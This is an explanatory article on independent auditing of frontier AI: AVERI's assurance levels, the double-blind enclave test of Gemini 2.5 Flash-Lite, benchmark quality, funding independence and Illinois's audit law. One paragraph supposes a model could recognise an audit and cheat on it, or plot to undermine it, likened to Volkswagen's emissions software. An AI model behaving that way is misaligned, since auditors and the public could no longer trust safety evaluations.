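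AAL-4 is for people who think the company would cheat. Several teams independently check the hardware and destroy samples of it to look for tampering. They inspect sites without notice, and employees can earn a reward for reporting computing power that the company has hidden. Someone might still invent a new way to cheat, but according to the paper, this level is strong enough to support an agreement between the US and China.

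In *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed deception as the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution during it. With AI, the company and the model could each cheat on a test, and the model might do so without the company knowing. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought there were "at least a few months" before models could carry out sophisticated plots to undermine an audit. They expected auditors to need stronger methods by then.

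### Problems with the scheme

Audits could easily become a box-ticking exercise. Once a company knows what the auditors measure, it can improve its results without making anything safer. Bogen warned that vague terms encourage "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists false confidence and "safety washing" among the possible limitations of audits, although two Apollo staff helped write AVERI's paper. AVERI's own terms could also create some false confidence. Brundage and his colleagues admit that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards, but they call it one, so a company could advertise that it had passed an audit without mentioning the level.

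They would require every audit report to state its level, and would let auditors choose their own methods and widen an investigation when they find something unexpected. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects the firms that audit public companies. The US created the PCAOB after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

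The AI version would set standards, subject to government approval, and could fine auditors or take away their accreditation. It might test the quality of an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. It would pay better than government to compete for experts. Several governments might appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

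More than two decades after Enron, the PCAOB's inspectors still find auditors who follow procedures but risk missing the larger problem. An overseer can expose bad audits and punish the people responsible, but it can't guarantee that auditors use good judgement. Creating a similar overseer for AI would also require new laws. Until then, the paper's plan depends on pressure from customers, investors and insurers, supported by public reports on audit quality at least every quarter. Brundage expected AVERI to do some of this work without formal powers.

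Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates are rough, and they give no calculation for them. They put AAL-3 and AAL-4 in the same range of several million dollars a year, although AAL-4 adds more teams, inspections and hardware tests. They hope automation will bring costs down, but concede that auditors may spend the savings on more computing power as the risks grow. For the largest companies, even a tenfold error in the estimates would probably matter less than the loss of secrecy. But Brundage and colleagues accept that some small start-ups might not launch a product because they could not afford even a basic audit.

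Audits could not have reached the higher levels in January 2026 through spending alone. The paper described AAL-3 as at least "very difficult" and AAL-4 as "infeasible" at the time, and its dates for both depended on large investments starting soon. Auditors would have to be sure they had seen everything, even though an employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. They would also need to check secret information without creating a new way for it to leak.

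Brundage and colleagues suggest starting with existing methods, such as vetting auditors, dividing secrets among them and placing them inside companies, as US regulators do with inspectors at nuclear plants. Meanwhile, researchers would develop cryptographic proofs and hardware that can confirm a fact without revealing the data behind it. An early experiment on protected hardware tested a model far smaller than a frontier system. The plan is sensible, but its dates are better read as targets than forecasts.

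A lack of standards is the most serious problem, because better auditing cannot solve it. Existing laws generally require companies to have a safety policy but let them decide much of what it says. Auditors might often have to judge a company by its own rules, which tend to set a very high bar for calling a risk unacceptable. AEF-1, an early standard for outside evaluators, covers the terms on which they work but not how safe an AI system has to be.

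Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to apply the industry's best practices, even informal ones. They mention proposals for governments to decide how much risk is acceptable and leave private organisations to find the cheapest way to stay below that level. The 2020 paper described a similar "regulatory market", in which private bodies would compete to design the detailed oversight. Unless someone sets the acceptable level of risk, even an AAL-4 audit might show only that a company had followed a weak policy.

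## What AVERI has done, and what it shows about access, payment and law

AVERI does not plan to do many of these audits itself. Brundage told Kahn that accounting firms, testing firms or new start-ups could do the regular work. AVERI studies what audits should involve, builds tools for them and argues for policies that would encourage them. It also runs a few pilots to go, in Brundage's words, "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100".

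The institute launched with seven staff, including Brundage. It had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted in order to employ 14 people for two years. Its advisers include Dean Ball and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who helped develop the idea of regulatory markets. In the summer of 2026, AVERI ran its first prominent pilot, a safety test of a Google model. The test hid the questions from Google and the model from AVERI.

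### Secret questions for a secret model

An outsider who tests a model through the company's ordinary online service has to send the company the test questions. If the company then trains on them, deliberately or by accident, later scores mean little. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the joint technical report on the pilot, cites earlier research as strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. Evaluators could avoid the problem by running the model on their own machines, but Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has handed over frontier weights for this purpose.

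AVERI and Google DeepMind announced their alternative on 27 August 2026. To test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, supplied questions from AILuminate, its test of how readily a model gives harmful answers. The questions came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model separately, with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore.

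Both tests ran in a secure enclave, which encrypts everything in its memory so that even the owner of the data centre cannot read it. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone can check the signature against certificates that the chip maker publishes, so people who send data to the enclave can confirm which program will handle it. The cloud provider and the chip maker would normally have to collude to defeat this protection.

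Trask and colleagues illustrate the next step with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes everything. Once they have checked that the enclave is running that program, they can safely send it their balances.

In an AI test, the weights and the questions take the place of the bank balances. The code may contain trade secrets too, so the two sides can't simply read each other's programs. Each side can black out parts of its code, as long as a software check confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

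The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers its questions and test code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. The only special power this brings is the ability to switch the enclave off.
3. Both ask the enclave for its signed fingerprint and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the questions to practise on.
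5. Both upload their real code and secret material.
6. Each reviews the other's code, with the secret parts blacked out, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they have agreed should receive it.

In AVERI's test, only AVERI could decrypt the questions and answers, and its staff graded the answers. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises the *AVERI Pilot Report* by Carly Tryens, AVERI's head of executive operations. Neither AVERI nor Google published a score.

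Two years earlier, in 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried an earlier version of the technology with GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software used in both trials, notes in its announcement *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the earlier trial had no real secrets to protect. Encryption now adds less than 5% to the computation, and Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

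### What AVERI still had to take on trust

The pilot did not fully follow its own design. Running Gemini on open-source components alone would have taken Google too much engineering work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code, and the software could not confirm that every hidden part used only approved operations. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this and write that AVERI accepted the arrangement. Google also owned the cloud, and its services signed and verified the report that identified the enclave's software, so AVERI relied partly on Google to confirm that the questions were hidden from Google.

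In Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write less guardedly that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is true if the enclave and the uninspected code worked as intended. Other enclaves have not worked as intended. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that a security review found 28 problems in WhatsApp's system, eight of them severe. WhatsApp loaded some settings after the enclave had taken its fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have added harmful code that the fingerprint would not reveal.

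The pilot still protected the questions better than the usual contract, under which a company promises not to keep them. It made an accidental leak into training data much less likely, and a deliberate one would have required Google to tamper with a system that several other organisations were examining. That is probably good enough for a test of hate speech, but a government testing for knowledge of secret weapons would have reason to ask for stronger protection.

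Google also chose, or at least agreed to, an easy model for the pilot. When it made Flash-Lite generally available in July 2025, Google described it as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family. The pilot needed only one graphics processor. The partners call Flash-Lite "frontier-class", but by August 2026 it was probably more than a year behind the best systems, which would put it outside AVERI's definition of frontier AI. Trask and colleagues have not yet extended the method to the largest models, which need many processors working together.

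The pilot was close to AAL-1 on AVERI's scale of assurance levels, since AVERI tested only one model. Keeping the score private was reasonable in a trial of the method, but the public learned nothing about whether Gemini was safe. Fifteen of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation and four list AVERI, so the tested company helped write the public account of the trial.

### Whether the questions are any good

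Even a completely secret test can measure the wrong thing. Sean McGregor, an AVERI staff member, had worked on this problem before the institute's launch. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone deciding whether to use a model. It also listed 196 precautions and combined the two lists into a scoring system called BenchRisk.

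BenchRisk gives each possible failure a severity between 0 and 1 and assumes at first that it is certain to happen. Risk is severity multiplied by likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for reducing it. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can learn to beat it. The reviewers rated the severity of this failure at 0.8. AILuminate restricts repeated runs, which they judged to cut the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and AILuminate earns 0.56 points. The researchers add up such points in five categories and convert each total to a scale from 0 to 100.

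AILuminate came first, with an average of 74. A private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI came second with 61, and no other benchmark scored above 51. The top two were furthest ahead on longevity, or how well a benchmark keeps its value once developers know about it. AILuminate scored 75 on this and the private ARC-AGI 52, while none of the other 24 scored above 28. The others scored low mostly because academics publish their questions so that others can repeat their work. Double-blind testing helps a benchmark last, but it doesn't improve coverage, where AILuminate had its lowest score, 51.

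The ranking deserves some caution, because one of BenchRisk's authors also helped to create AILuminate. The scores also depend heavily on judgement. When five of the researchers separately scored another benchmark, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions, which McGregor and colleagues describe as moderate agreement overall. The researchers take benchmark creators at their word about precautions that outsiders can't see. A good score means the creators guarded against many known mistakes, but a model could pass such a benchmark and still be dangerous in ways the benchmark doesn't cover.

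BenchRisk may be more useful in an audit than as a ranking. Brundage suggests that auditors could apply it to a company's internal tests and vouch for their quality without publishing the questions. BenchRisk's reliance on the word of test creators would then matter less, because auditors would have their own evidence.

AVERI is also a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and its staff helped write AEF-1, the forum's first standard. Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" for audits. The gold standard would specify when a company should let auditors see how it trains its models and whether auditors should work on company laptops.

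### Who pays

AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. At launch its donors were Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, the Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, the AI Underwriting Company, Geoff Ralston and Craig Falls. Several current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies also gave money. No donor supplied more than half of AVERI's funding. MINT Research reports that when someone asked on X whether Google DeepMind had paid for the pilot, Brundage replied that AVERI "didn't take any compensation for this work".

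AVERI does accept API credits, the kind of help that OpenAI offered Brundage in 2024. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had offered them by the launch, and Microsoft has since done the same. Credits can't pay salaries, and having six suppliers makes it easier to criticise any one of them, but a researcher who needs a company's models for daily work still has something to lose by criticising it.

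METR, the testing nonprofit, also accepts free use of models and takes no money from AI companies, but it turns down donations from frontier companies' employees. AVERI welcomes them, and Brundage told Kahn that such donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true of those who give, though some of them probably own shares in the companies that AVERI wants auditors to examine. The AI Underwriting Company has an interest too, since it insures AI and writes standards that auditors could check, but an interest in more audits is less worrying than an interest in lenient ones.

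These rules protect a think tank, but donations could not support a whole auditing industry. AVERI's target budget is $6.5 million a year, which by its own estimates might cover AAL-3 audits of one or two companies.

AI companies could pay their auditors, as other companies pay their financial auditors, since they create the risks and can easily afford the fees. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and a company can look for an auditor who will be. Brundage sees financial auditing as a warning of this. According to MINT Research, his most confident view is that the field should adopt an explicit policy on payment, because otherwise it will drift towards client funding and weak standards.

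One of the two alternatives he has raised is for the industry to pay into a common fund, so that no auditor depends on a single client. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* sets out such a scheme and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start it by convening its founding members and providing the initial funding. A common fund would weaken each company's hold over its auditor, but if the companies' own association ran it, they would keep some collective power, since they could all prefer cheap and lenient audits.

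The other is a rule that companies "can pay but not select". It deals more directly with companies shopping around for a friendly auditor, because they can't reward one with another contract. But somebody else has to choose the auditor, and would need the expertise to choose well and the independence to resist lobbying. A regulator could make the choice, or the "auditor of auditors" that AVERI proposes.

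Independence also depends on where auditors expect to work next. Few people understand both the technology and its governance, and the companies under audit can offer them very well-paid jobs. Brundage suggested to Kahn that audit firms, cybersecurity testers, AI safety nonprofits and academics could form mixed "dream teams". Such teams would ease the skills shortage, but a member could still be hoping for a job at the company.

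### Audits by choice and by law

Brundage has named several groups that could push companies into audits without a law. Businesses could ask for an audit before buying an AI system, insurers before covering its use, and investors before putting in money. In January 2026 he said that insurance was "certainly moving quickly", but his evidence was many conversations with insurers and the donation from the AI Underwriting Company. Commercial pressure is also limited because customers care whether the product works and insurers care about claims they might have to pay, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who had no contract with anyone involved.

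The companies accept outside testing in principle. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says such testing can build confidence in safety claims and add expertise, but should complement internal work and take place "where appropriate". Under a voluntary system, the company decides when testing is appropriate. METR's review at OpenAI in August 2026, after a security incident involving OpenAI's AI agents, shows how much a willing company can allow and how it can limit an inquiry. The reviewers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, but the scope they had agreed with the company excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training.

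In his launch post, Brundage argued that outside scrutiny of a technology usually either jumps after an accident that kills many people or grows slowly over decades. He based this on scores he had asked several AI systems to produce, and warned readers not to take the details too seriously. If the pattern is right, waiting for customers and insurers could take too long. He told Kahn he hoped to have auditing in place before a crisis.

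AVERI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From January 2028, they must hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with it, and must publish a summary of the result.

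Earlier laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to explain how they manage serious risks and to report incidents, but not to have an independent auditor check what they say. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois law as a move from disclosure to verification.

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give qualified outside evaluators enough access, information and time to test models that could pose systemic risks. It leaves out much of the company-wide audit that AVERI wants. The EU was still working out who should count as qualified in June 2026, when the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and skilled these evaluators should be.

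A legal duty to be audited covers companies that would never volunteer, and competitors know they all face it. It can also lead to bad audits if it takes effect before there are enough good auditors. Brundage has warned against auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. The delay until 2028 gives auditors some time to prepare, but it also means the first compulsory audits will come after his bet with Marcus has ended.

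The Illinois audits will be narrower than the ones AVERI has proposed. They will check only compliance with the law, so a company with a weak safety policy could still pass. The company will also hire the auditor, the arrangement Brundage worries about.

The penalties are small for businesses of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them. By AVERI's estimates, one AAL-2 audit costs roughly $1 million. A company worried only about the fine might not find a thorough audit worth buying, though companies would probably care more about the publicity.

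The law could still matter well beyond Illinois, because developers sell the same models across the country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' similar laws have in effect created a national standard. However, only Illinois requires the audit. President Trump had already signed an executive order against states that regulate AI themselves, and a federal law overriding Illinois's could remove the audit requirement before any company had to meet it.
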